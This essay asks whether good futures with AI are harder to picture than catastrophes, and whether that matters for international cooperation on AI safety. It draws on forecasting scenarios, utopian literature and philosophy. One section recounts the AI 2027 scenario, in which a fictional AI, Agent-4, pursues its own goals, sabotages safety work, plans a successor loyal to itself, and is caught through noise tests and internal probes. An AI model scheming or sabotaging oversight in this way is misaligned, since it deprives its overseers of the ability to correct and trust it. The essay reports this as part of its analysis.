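# Why a good future with AI is harder to imagine than catastrophe, and whether this affects cooperation on safe AI

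## What the claim is, and what pictures of the AI future exist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that does such work far better than the best people. Several companies are trying to build both. Novelists, researchers, executives and civil servants have written about the post-AGI future, the world that would follow. Some describe human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or another catastrophe on that scale. Others describe cured diseases, cheap energy and plenty for everyone.

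Many people who worry about catastrophe think hopeful writing about AI is much weaker than writing about disaster. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write a well-known scenario of AI disaster, complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like". *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the Future of Life Institute's page listing the nonprofit's storytelling projects, opens with the same worry that positive visions "are in short supply" while warnings of dystopia are common.

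People who make this complaint usually also claim that the shortage harms coordination, meaning agreement among companies or states to act together on AI safety, for example through shared limits, inspection or a joint pause. They argue roughly that limits mean giving something up now, and people do that more readily when they can see what they will gain. If all they can see is a danger, each developer may decide that it is safest to be ahead. That produces an AI race, in which everyone moves faster or takes less care for fear that a rival will get there first.

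There are two claims, one about imagination and one about cooperation, and either could be true without the other. Good futures might be very hard to picture, but governments might still reach agreement out of fear. Or hopeful pictures might be scarce only because films about disaster sell more tickets, in which case the solution is to fund more hopeful ones.

### Shared hope or shared fear

Those who think the shortage of good pictures matters for cooperation argue that a shared dream can create common ground because it gives people something to build together, while a threat only tells them what to avoid. They also think a good picture draws talented people and money into safety work and keeps the attention of a public that might otherwise tire of doom. Alexander's version is more hard-headed. If AI is as powerful as the forecasters expect, he argues, it will create a surplus large enough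 to satisfy everybody, including the people who want no slowdown at all. An enthusiast who hopes for a cancer cure by 2050 could have it by 2035 under a careful plan. Those who want speed and those who want safety could then strike a bargain, provided that both sides can see the surplus.

The rival hypothesis is that people agree far more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Nearly every moral and religious tradition counts mass death and permanent subjugation as bad. A description of a good world has to take sides on matters where those traditions disagree, such as how far to alter human bodies, how much to leave to machines, who owns what, and whether artificial minds have rights. In the forum discussion *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, one commenter asserted, without giving data, that people's values overlap more in what they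 reject than in what they pursue. If this is right, fear is a better basis for a treaty than hope, and a detailed picture of a good future might even do damage by giving the parties something new to fight over.

The two views disagree most about the effect of describing a good future in more detail. If shared hope leads rivals to cooperate, more detail should make them readier to accept limits, but if shared fear does, more detail should divide them. The shared-fear view still has a problem, because "no catastrophe" describes an enormous range of worlds, including a comfortable dictatorship, and gives nobody a specific future to work toward.

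### Counting the pictures

Whether good futures are under-imagined depends on what one measures. The simplest measure is the number of hopeful pictures. Another is how detailed they are. A thick picture describes daily life, institutions and the route there, while a thin one only lists benefits or harms. The route should also be measured separately, because a detailed picture can still lack a theory of transition, an account of how the world gets from the present to that future.

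Film supports the complaint that bad AI futures outnumber good ones. In *The Terminator*, a military computer starts a nuclear war; in *The Matrix*, machines farm people for energy; and in *Ex Machina*, a robot manipulates the man who has come to test it. *Her* is gentler but still ends in loss. Recent popular books also tend to be about catastrophe, from James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Famous exceptions include *Star Trek*, in which a united humanity explores space, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machine minds run a society without want. AI company chiefs often cite the Culture novels.

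But films are weak evidence about what people can imagine, because stories need conflict and disasters supply it. Gloomy fiction is also no better than hopeful fiction at explaining how its future comes about. The Culture is already ancient when the novels begin, so readers learn little about how to found such a society, and *The Terminator* explains the origin of its war in a few lines of dialogue.

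Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied three decades of *New York Times* articles and reported in 2017 that discussion of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop the systems they have built) had grown in the later years, and so had hopes for medicine and education. Their data end well before ChatGPT, so they can't show the tone of the news today, but they do rule out the strongest form of the complaint, that the public only ever hears bad news about AI.

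AI companies produce many hopeful pictures of the future, but these pictures are thin. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reviews what the heads of the leading companies have said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written at the greatest length, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Sam Altman of OpenAI has published several essays, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have made remarks in interviews. They name benefits including cures for disease, better mental health, material abundance and excellent education. Forethought calls this "a far cry from a complete positive vision".

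Such lists leave out questions of power, scarcity and stability. A cure for cancer does not settle who governs the company that found it. Abundance cannot give everybody the highest rank or the house with the best view, since those goods are scarce by nature. A world in which AI cures diseases and changes nothing else would probably not last, because someone would push the technology further.

Ted Underwood (2025), a literary scholar, has a different objection. In the future on offer, superintelligence takes over from human agency and science speeds up, but "it's not clear what we get to do in this picture". His example is Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us but feel important to the people doing them. Underwood does not find this motivating, and a reader could see why without doubting any of the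 promised benefits.

Governments and think tanks mostly write scenarios that fall between utopia and catastrophe. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rates its futures on scales such as security, cooperation and distribution. In one of them, the economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs and developers give safety less attention as they race. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives each scenario two endings. In one scenario, "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and ends up doing useful, narrow work.

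Detailed pictures of any AI future, good or bad, were rare until recently. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, says that "very few people have even attempted to articulate any plausible path" through superintelligence. Much writing about catastrophe is as short on detail as the executives' lists, which complicates the usual contrast with good futures. A short paragraph ending in extinction is no more detailed than one ending in a cure for cancer, though it may be easier to remember.

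### A detailed catastrophe and a detailed success

The forecasters' scenario is the best case for comparison, because some of the same people later described a good future at similar length. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than a hundred people.

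OpenBrain uses its AI for AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without it, and by June 2027 the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. China pools its laboratories, steals one of the American models and stays roughly two months behind. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. It is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed.

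Agent-4 is misaligned, which means that its goals differ from those its makers intended. In the scenario, this happens because training rewarded success at hard tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goal of advancing AI research, treats the company's rules as an annoyance, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds evidence of misalignment but no proof. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety work when researchers add random noise to them, which suggests that they had been spending effort on sabotage, and probes of the system's internal activity keep flagging the topic of takeover. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the White House sets up a joint oversight committee, and the committee has to choose between shelving Agent-4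 and keeping the American lead.

The story has two endings. If the committee races on, humanity dies out. In the hopeful ending, the committee slows down. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the United States then pools its computing power, outside researchers join the safety work, and the company returns to systems whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and officials, which leaves a handful of people in charge of the world. They offer China resources in space in exchange for its cooperation.

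Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote to *AI 2027* that the hopeful ending was "overall more difficult" to write than the disastrous one, because they were aiming for a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation". They wrote the disastrous ending first, with no particular ending in mind. They repeatedly asked what would happen next, writing one period at a time until the story finished, then threw the draft away and started again. This process led them to disaster. They wrote the hopeful ending afterwards, and it went through several versions.

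This is one team's experience, and the difficulty came partly from having already assumed a fierce race, very fast progress and training methods that produce misaligned systems. A writer with milder assumptions might ask "what happens next?" just as honestly and arrive at a pleasant future. In *AI in 2035*, the blogger stdm takes a similar approach, judging imminent superintelligence very unlikely and describing a humane 2035 on that basis.

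Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, then spent most of a year on a good future that does include superintelligence. The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan has the following steps.

- **The deal.** In the late 2020s an American president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, because it shares the fear of losing control and because a tie is better for it than the defeat it expects.
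- **Inspection.** Neither side trusts the other. Both take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (the authors reckon that they could find 98.5%) and move them into data centres that the rival's auditors may enter.
- **The climb.** In the early 2030s companies go on training better models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.
- **The pause.** In the mid-2030s everyone stops at AI on the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these systems, under guard and watching one another, work on the alignment problem.
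- **The handover.** Around 2040, once people have good reason to trust the AIs, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons and keep ordinary policy for themselves. Superintelligence comes after that.

The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Kokotajlo, 2026) also discusses how to keep the deal reversible in case it fails. New data centres would either have kill switches that the rival controls or be built in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would then be roughly back where they began, instead of restarting the race with far more computing power.

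The picture is detailed about money and machines. A "citizen's dividend" pays each American $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, robots have put up new apartment buildings, and everybody feels incredibly wealthy by the standards of a decade before. When the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked what this would be like to live through, Kokotajlo was much less specific about the social side. He said such things are "hard to predict", but that old political factions would dissolve, new ideologies would appear, and there would be "massive disruption and changes — some good, some bad". The picture leaves mostly open what people would do with their days, which was Underwood's question about Altman. That question doesn't arise in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because everyone dies.

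*Plan A* does have a theory of transition, but it relies on an unusual condition. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would. Long supplements cover the engineering of inspection, but the scenario assumes the political will in Washington. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader who praised the scenario objected that it seems to assume political leaders will see AI as the safety community does by 2028, and that it never considers that a government so alarmed might take over the AI companies. Its authors put the chance of *Plan A* or something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

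Those odds show that people can imagine a good future in detail without expecting it to happen. Thomas Larsen, a member of the small team that produced this one, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo". The team still gave its good future dates, institutions and a route, which is more than most pessimists have done for a bad one.

### Attempts to produce good futures to order

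Other organisations have tried to produce more hopeful pictures of the future. The Future of Life Institute ran a worldbuilding competition in 2022 on the premise that media depictions of the future are "overwhelmingly dystopian", and asked for detailed roadmaps to a desirable world. A screenwriting competition the same year invited pilot scripts in which AI does good, the climate problem eases and peace advances. The institute also lists a podcast about a world in 2045 that has avoided climate crisis, major war and the worst of AI. A course in "backcasting" has students imagine a desirable 2035 and reason backwards to the present. *Tomorrow's AI*, from August 2025, presents 13 interactive scenarios, some good and some bad.

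Competitions like these show that people can write hopeful worlds when they are asked to and offered a prize. This supports the view that such worlds are rare more because of low demand than lack of imagination. We can't tell from this whether the worlds are believable, or whether anyone outside the contest would want to live in them.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, announced two scenarios for 2035 in *Two new AI futures mapped out*, with timelines, tensions and the conditions each would need. In one, society builds powerful AI as a controllable tool that speeds up progress without replacing people. The other relies on "d/acc", the idea of speeding up decentralised, democratic and defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The institute also posted questions about the key milestones on Metaculus, a forecasting site, so that outsiders could estimate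 how likely the steps were, a check that few visions of the future, hopeful or gloomy, allow.

The tool scenario, stdm's 2035 and the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" all reach a livable world through AI that stays limited, either because the technology stalls or because people choose to limit it. That may be wise policy or a sound forecast, but it avoids the part that *AI 2027* found hard.

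The World Economic Forum's 2021 report *Positive AI Economic Futures* describes scenarios in which AI raises productivity and creates new industries by 2030. It also warns about inequality, concentrated power and lost jobs, and proposes investment in skills, better governance and international cooperation as remedies.

Specialists who have looked for a good outcome with superintelligence say it is hard to find. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* says that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected", and that the best plan available seemed to be to ask the AI what to do "and hope property rights hold". It adds that the future is not a total mystery and that doom is not obvious. Part of the difficulty may be a lack of effort. The workshop's organiser, who wrote the summary, regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise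 hypotheses, and thought that experts in general speculate too little, maybe because it looks amateurish.

In *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, Wehner (2025) describes taking a course on AGI strategy and "bouncing off" the positive visions on the reading list. Each one seemed unrealistic because of some obvious problem, and dreaming seemed a distraction from avoiding doom. He later changed his mind and now urges every pessimist to picture the future they are fighting for. His first reaction suggests that readers may judge hopeful scenarios more harshly than frightening ones. One flaw is enough to make a plan for success fail, but a reader who finds a flaw in a disaster story can easily think of another way for things to go wrong.

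### How the hopes shrank

The people who first took superintelligence seriously had grand hopes for it. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Around 2000, Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list called SL4 discussed an intelligence explosion and the settlement of the universe, which they wanted to bring about. DeepMind's founders meant to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

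As the technology came closer, people in safety circles hoped for less. This was partly because researchers who came to think extinction likely put all their effort into preventing it. Rapid progress also drew people away from speculation and into practical work on existing models, and those who dealt with governments learned to leave out anything that sounded like science fiction. This account comes from insiders and nobody has measured these effects, but there is written evidence that people avoid sounding like science fiction. *AI 2027* remarks in another footnote that Amodei's essay promises a century of technological progress in a decade and still "strives to avoid 'sci-fi baggage'".

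*Plan A* works out what might follow superintelligence, including a scheme for dividing up the galaxies by auction. A co-author explained in a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum that the team had wanted to sketch concrete solutions instead of stopping at "handoff to the AIs". According to Astral Codex Ten, they moved the sketch from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find it too weird.

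## Why descriptions of a much better world put people off

Writers had trouble making good futures attractive long before AI forecasters worried about seeming weird in Washington. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for serious discussion of utopias, meaning futures much better than the present. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he reports that the only relevant academic field he found grew out of literary criticism. Its annual conference was very small, attendees commonly told him they had come because it was close by, and much of the talk there was about dystopias.

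One common explanation for people's contempt for utopias is that twentieth-century communism promised a perfect society and killed millions. Philosophers such as Karl Popper concluded that aiming at utopia leads to violence. Karnofsky doubts that this explains the contempt, since people with strong views about today's politics are often as ready as utopians to excuse bad means. He blames the descriptions themselves, which nearly always make a utopia sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

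### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming trouble, and friendships depend partly on jokes at someone's expense and on getting through hardships together. A world without trouble seems to make all of this impossible.

Descriptions of a much better world sound homogeneous because a writer has to describe a particular way of life, and any one way of life appeals to only a small part of the population. When readers imagine everyone living like that, they suspect that people are being forced to.

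The alien quality is harder to explain. People value many things about their lives that they could not list, so a world very different from ours seems to be missing something, even to a reader who can't say what.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Members work about four hours a day, choose a new workplace whenever they like, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, yet Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. His impression worsened with further details, such as the collective raising of children, a taboo on thanking individuals, and counsellors who help members follow a code of self-control.

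By then it sounded to him almost exactly like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, published in 1932 as a warning. In the novel, the state breeds and raises all children, and a boy recalls as "horrible" having to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. A character called the Savage demands the right to be unhappy, and accepts that this includes typhoid. Critics admire Huxley for turning a utopia into a dystopia, but Karnofsky suspects that this is "the kind of transmutation that writes itself".

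The books do differ in whether people can leave. That matters a great deal to residents, but it hardly shows in a list of customs. Karnofsky was also reacting to Wikipedia's summary of *Walden Two*, and a summary that leaves out the characters may make any community sound colder.

Fiction writers have their own reason to avoid contented people, because a story needs a problem. *How the Ethisizer almost broke story*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the literary scholar Jonathan Gottschall, who defines a story as a character, a problem and an attempt to get out of it. But the summary of *Walden Two* isn't meant as a story, and it still put Karnofsky off, so the need for a plot can't be the whole explanation.

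A writer could try to avoid all three complaints by leaving out daily life and promising only freedom. The philosopher Robert Nozick did roughly this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His utopia is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, and anyone unhappy with theirs can leave and start another. Nozick argues that people differ too much for any single way of life to be best for all of them. *What if AI development goes well*, an essay defending the study of ideal AI institutions, quotes his list of examples, which includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner, Gandhi, "you, and your parents".

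Karnofsky calls describing a much better world a kind of paradox. A vision built on choice is hard to picture and so not very compelling, but making it specific enough to picture risks repelling people.

### What people say when asked

Karnofsky also collected the most appealing utopias he could find, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people on the survey platform Positly to rate them out of 5. None averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated one resembled Nozick's. People can do whatever they want as long as they leave others alone, and everyone can afford whatever they want, feels happy and has strong friendships. This result surprised him because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had built around government "performed horribly".

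Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that single properties did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored 4.5 or higher.

These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The respondents were paid internet users with one political leaning, judging short texts mostly taken from old fiction or written by Karnofsky himself. The highest-rated text described wealth, happiness and friendship as well as freedom, so we can't tell from its score which of these appealed to people. A whole world also gives readers more to object to than a single property does, so anyone would expect it to score lower. And the two essays give no rating for a plain description of life today, which might not have reached 4 either.

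More recent polling found lukewarm reactions even to a one-sentence description of a better world. *My hobby*, a blog post about online polls of Americans, asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and live well while robots did the rest. 51% said it would, and 25% were opposed. In case the robots had put people off, the pollster tried a version in which goods appeared by magic, but support fell to 38%. A third version, in which everyone earned ten times as much in real terms, got 39%.

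The samples were small (200 to 500 people), and the author admits to being confused by the results. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *My hobby* suggested that respondents distrust anything too good to be true, or that work would no longer feel meaningful if it were optional. Another reader noticed a difference in wording. When the pollster asked people whether they themselves would choose to live forever in perfect health, with the freedom to change their minds, 66% said yes. Perhaps people like having an option themselves but are uneasy about a world where everybody has it. Nobody has tested this properly, but it is close to what Karnofsky means by homogeneity.

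People can dislike other people's utopias and still want to work for a better society. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page warns that people may lose the motivation to work for a good future if nobody can imagine one worth living in. Yet Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) found in *Functions of Utopia* that prompting people to think about a utopia made them more willing to criticise their society and try to change it. The study measured intentions, which are easier to state than to act on. Still, people who imagine their own utopia may avoid the objections they would raise to a stranger's.

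### Happiness as relief

George Orwell's "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (1943) is the classic version of the complaint that descriptions of a much better world are dull. He published it in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman. Karnofsky dates the essay to 1948, but The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works* confirms that it appeared in 1943.

Orwell begins with Charles Dickens, whose Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy. They enjoy their dinner because a full meal is so rare for them: "The wolf is at the door, but he is wagging his tail." Their happiness depends on this contrast, so it can't be permanent. Orwell then reviews attempts to depict permanent happiness and finds them all dreary. H. G. Wells imagines a world without war, dirt or disease, but Orwell thinks nobody wants to live in it. Jonathan Swift writes savagely about human beings, but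 his ideal creatures are wise horses who avoid quarrels and passion and seem rather glad to die. Preachers can terrify a congregation with descriptions of hell, but they fall back on words like "bliss" to describe heaven.

Orwell concludes that people may be unable to imagine happiness except as relief. Overworked peasants, for example, pictured heaven as endless rest. He compares most inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. Scientific American's *What's Your Utopia?*, which collects students' answers, includes a modern example from a student who would abolish cancer and third-world living standards but adds that "little things like the common cold can stay".

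Thin pictures of the AI future are mostly of this kind. A list of cured diseases appeals to people who fear those diseases, but it doesn't show how healthy people would spend their days. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* therefore advises writers to describe a typical day for someone already used to utopia, rather than the moment they hear the good news. Orwell advised naming a direction and leaving out the detail. He thought socialists were fighting for human brotherhood and could not say exactly what a peaceful world would be like. He also believed that fascism came partly from the wish to escape a world that was too rational and too comfortable. If he was right, promises of abundance can provoke opposition as well as win support.

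Yudkowsky explains the dullness differently. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin might agree that life had improved, but much of it would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. A future that is really better than the present should do the same to us. Utopian writers want to reassure their readers, so they remove whatever might shock them and make the utopia boring.

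As an experiment, Yudkowsky designed a world out of ideas that seemed arguably good but offended him. One idea was to keep scientific knowledge secret so that people could have the pleasure of discovering it themselves. He found this world more attractive than any of his serious proposals, and began to wonder whether textbooks were a mistake. He had published only a glimpse of it, so readers can't check whether others would find it attractive too. He also concedes that most shocking changes would be for the worse, so shock is not a useful sign of progress. And making a utopia shocking to keep it from being dull also makes it more alien, which Karnofsky thinks is what puts people off.

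### One world at three levels of detail

The shortest description of a world where AI does all the necessary work might be "Machines do the necessary work, and people spend their time as they like." Most heads of AI companies give about this much detail. The sentence contains little to offend anyone, but it doesn't show what daily life would be like. Readers have to imagine that themselves, and one will think of a long summer holiday while another thinks of unemployment. The robot question in *My hobby* was about this detailed, and it had already put off a quarter of respondents.

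A second description adds institutions. Every adult receives an equal share of what the machines produce and may not sell it. Schools teach music, sport and crafts instead of preparing children for jobs. Each town votes on what its machines will build. A reader can begin to picture the place, but each sentence also settles something people disagree about. An ambitious reader wants a way to earn more than the neighbours, a devout family wants its children to study scripture, and plenty of people would hate the town meetings. The world starts to sound homogeneous because one set of rules applies to everybody.

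The third description follows a resident for a day. Ines is 58, but tiny machines that work in her blood while she sleeps keep her as fit as a woman of 30. She practises the cello all morning, although her neighbour learned to play it last week by having his memory edited. At lunch she quarrels with her brother, who died years ago and lives on as software. In the evening her quartet plays Schubert to eleven friends, and any machine in the building could play it better.

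Now the world is alien. Some readers will be put off by the brother, and others will wonder why Ines bothers to practise. The writer could take out the memory editing and the brother, but then a sharp reader will ask why a civilisation with such machines never invented anything stranger. The complaint about uniform rules also still applies, since Ines presumably lives under the same ones.

### What is left to do

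The question about the cello is the subject of Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024). Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI catastrophe a mainstream worry, imagines that superintelligence has arrived safely and that people have used it well. He calls the new condition "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose needs human effort any more.

Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means nobody has a job. Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem that a good leisure culture could deal with, with more room for art, sport, conversation and spirituality. Deep redundancy means even the things people do for their own benefit become pointless. Exercise is unnecessary if nanobots can condition the body overnight, and so is study if a machine can write knowledge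 into the brain.

Bostrom offers several defences against futility. Life could be full of pleasure and beauty, with minds better able to appreciate them. People could also take on "artificial purpose", as climbers do today when they walk up a mountain that a helicopter could reach. The Independent mentions another defence, "sociocultural entanglement", which includes making a gift by hand for someone you love. A scarf your father knitted matters because he made it, even if a machine could knit a better one.

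Some people want their effort to make a real difference, and the suggested ways to provide this are stranger. Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes one in which a person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". He is more sympathetic to the idea that only you can carry out your grandmother's last wish.

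Philosophers disagree about whether life would have meaning if people were redundant. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz's theory requires a meaningful life to produce value in the world, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

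Alexander has a more practical objection. *Deep Utopia* contains short stories about a fox and a space heater, but none about people living in a deep utopia, and after finishing the book he wasn't sure he could write such a story himself. He argues that even sport might not survive, because if scientists could calculate from your genes and training exactly how much you would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would mostly measure who skipped the fewest sessions. He preferred Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without utopian technology, where a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. But someone would still have to decide whether to rescue a dying climber who changes their mind and calls for help.

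### Menus, starships and baking contests

In his second essay, Karnofsky tries to get round the dilemma by describing a range of utopias. The most conservative is today's world without cancer. It isn't exciting, but hardly anyone would object to it, and readers can go on to remove anything else they agree is an evil. The most radical is a world where everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people consider a dystopia.

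In between, Karnofsky imagines a society in which nobody needs to work to live and people devote themselves to art, games and science. One artwork, which its audience calls a "song", lets you live the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce, until you walk into a bar and hear a song that fits the moment perfectly. People still have careers, fail at them and envy each other. In a more radical variant, nearly everyone has learned to be calm about failure, and Karnofsky admits that this already feels a little duller and stranger.

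His last proposal is a waiting room with four doors, one for each of these worlds. Residents choose a door and a rule for reconsidering, such as a password that brings them back at any time. They can also design new worlds and add them to the options. Karnofsky finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, although none of the four worlds satisfies him on its own. Like Nozick's framework, it deals with homogeneity by letting people live differently, which some writers see as a basis for political agreement. It leaves open who runs the waiting room and what children may choose.

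Fiction has had some success with utopias by keeping them in the background. Karnofsky thinks *Star Trek* and Banks's Culture novels work best, but most of their action takes place where an advanced civilisation meets a hostile one. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, the hero is so bored with the Culture that he leaves to compete in a cruel foreign empire. Readers like the Culture, but see it mainly as a home to return to.

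Television may come closer to showing an ordinary day in a good world. Karnofsky's *Utopia links* recommends *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, where people care intensely about cakes and football and nobody is starving. One of his readers nominated the film *Her*, because it has about as much heartbreak as a romantic comedy and the world's larger problems seem to be gone. These examples suggest that stories need something at stake but can do without violence or poverty.

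The economist Robin Hanson would disagree about what viewers want. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Hanson argues that people praise peace and prosperity to look good but really crave a fight they can win at someone else's expense. If he is right, a peaceful utopia would disappoint people however well anyone described it. Hanson could also cite the baking contest as evidence, since it has a winner.

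### The description or the world

Karnofsky thinks the problem lies mainly in describing such a world. He points out that today's world could easily sound like a dystopia to most people who lived a thousand years ago. A commenter on *What if AI development goes well* gives the example of an educated medieval European, who would be baffled by rulers not appointed by God and by peasant women doing intellectual work, and would expect floods and famines as punishment for so much moneylending. That reaction would be very weak evidence about whether modern life is good.

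This makes an unattractive description weak evidence against a world, but it doesn't show that the world is good. Writers since Plato have designed perfect societies that look dystopian today, and Forethought thinks these writers were wrong about what a perfect society would be. Our own designs would probably appal our descendants too, in which case some of readers' unease is justified.

Asking the inhabitants wouldn't settle the matter either. The state has conditioned Huxley's citizens to be happy, so they insist that they are. It would be better evidence if people who had tried other ways of life and were free to leave chose to stay. Karnofsky's waiting room allows for this, since even residents who choose to forget the exit can arrange to find themselves back in the room after ten years.

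The dullness seems to be mostly a fault of the descriptions, because a life with careers, rivalries and divorces would not be dull to live. Uniformity is a fault of the world itself if that world enforces it. A better world may come to seem less strange if change is slow and people can decline it. For example, attitudes to casual sex have moved some way towards those in *Brave New World*, as Karnofsky notes, but people who prefer monogamy can still have it. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, prefers the futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopia", a very good world that keeps getting slightly better, to any finished utopia.

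Better writing won't remove the worry about purpose. If technology could make all human effort unnecessary, a sensible reader might still refuse to live in that world, however well it was described. But reaching that point would take far more than cheap robots. People would still have plenty to do in a world without hunger or cancer, which nearly everyone already wants.

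## Why success takes more to specify than failure

A world without hunger or cancer could still be terrible if, for example, it had slavery or a dictator ruled it. One fault that serious is enough to make a future bad, so a very good future has to be free of every such fault. Good futures might therefore be hard to describe even for a writer who avoided all the problems of utopian fiction.

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that even if humanity avoids catastrophe, the future could fall far short of what is possible. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century at more than 80%, but expects the future after that to be worth less than 10% of the best one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best possible value (20% of 10%), while making the future after survival as good as possible would add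 72% (80% of 90%).

The low second figure rests partly on Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse. They define "eutopia" as a future at least 90% as good as the best humanity could realistically reach. They think very few futures qualify unless people deliberately aim for one.

### Adding and multiplying

The essay's simplest model treats the value of a future as a product of separate factors. Suppose there are eight, including happiness, freedom and variety, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on all eight is worth 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43, so it loses more than half of the possible value despite doing well on every factor. If one factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the other seven are perfect. Averaging the scores instead would give 0.9 for the first future and 0.875 for the second.

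MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate the value of futures whose score on each factor is random, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected product of the scores halves with each added factor. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. One better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48, and only around 1.5% of futures are worth even half that.

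Their main reason for multiplying is that one serious problem can spoil an otherwise excellent life. For example, chronic pain may make someone much less happy even if they have good friends, money and work. This is a fair objection to averaging, but it doesn't show that multiplying is right, since few people in chronic pain would call their lives worthless. The right method may be somewhere between averaging and multiplying, in which case a single flaw would do less damage than the model implies.

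The model also assumes that the factors are independent. In the discussion *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse pointed out that linking them would greatly raise the expected value without improving any single factor on average. For instance, if all five random scores were always equal, the expected value would be one sixth instead of one thirty-second. Such links are plausible because a society that reasons well about animals may also reason well about artificial minds.

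Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued in the same discussion that if a good future requires a great many things to go right, fixing a few of them still leaves a failure. Most of the value would then lie in worlds where wealth, bargaining and better reasoning systematically put things right, so he would rather protect those worlds from disruption. MacAskill replied that he would agree if there were a hundred such factors, but perhaps not if there were five. He added that people could also try to make a difference in worlds where society has got all but one of the factors right, or look for ways to improve all the factors together.

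*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a scale starting at zero leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. MacAskill mostly sets such futures aside to concentrate on improving good ones. Including them would give people more reason to worry about missing a good future, though it would not widen the range of futures that count as good.

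### Flaws that nobody notices

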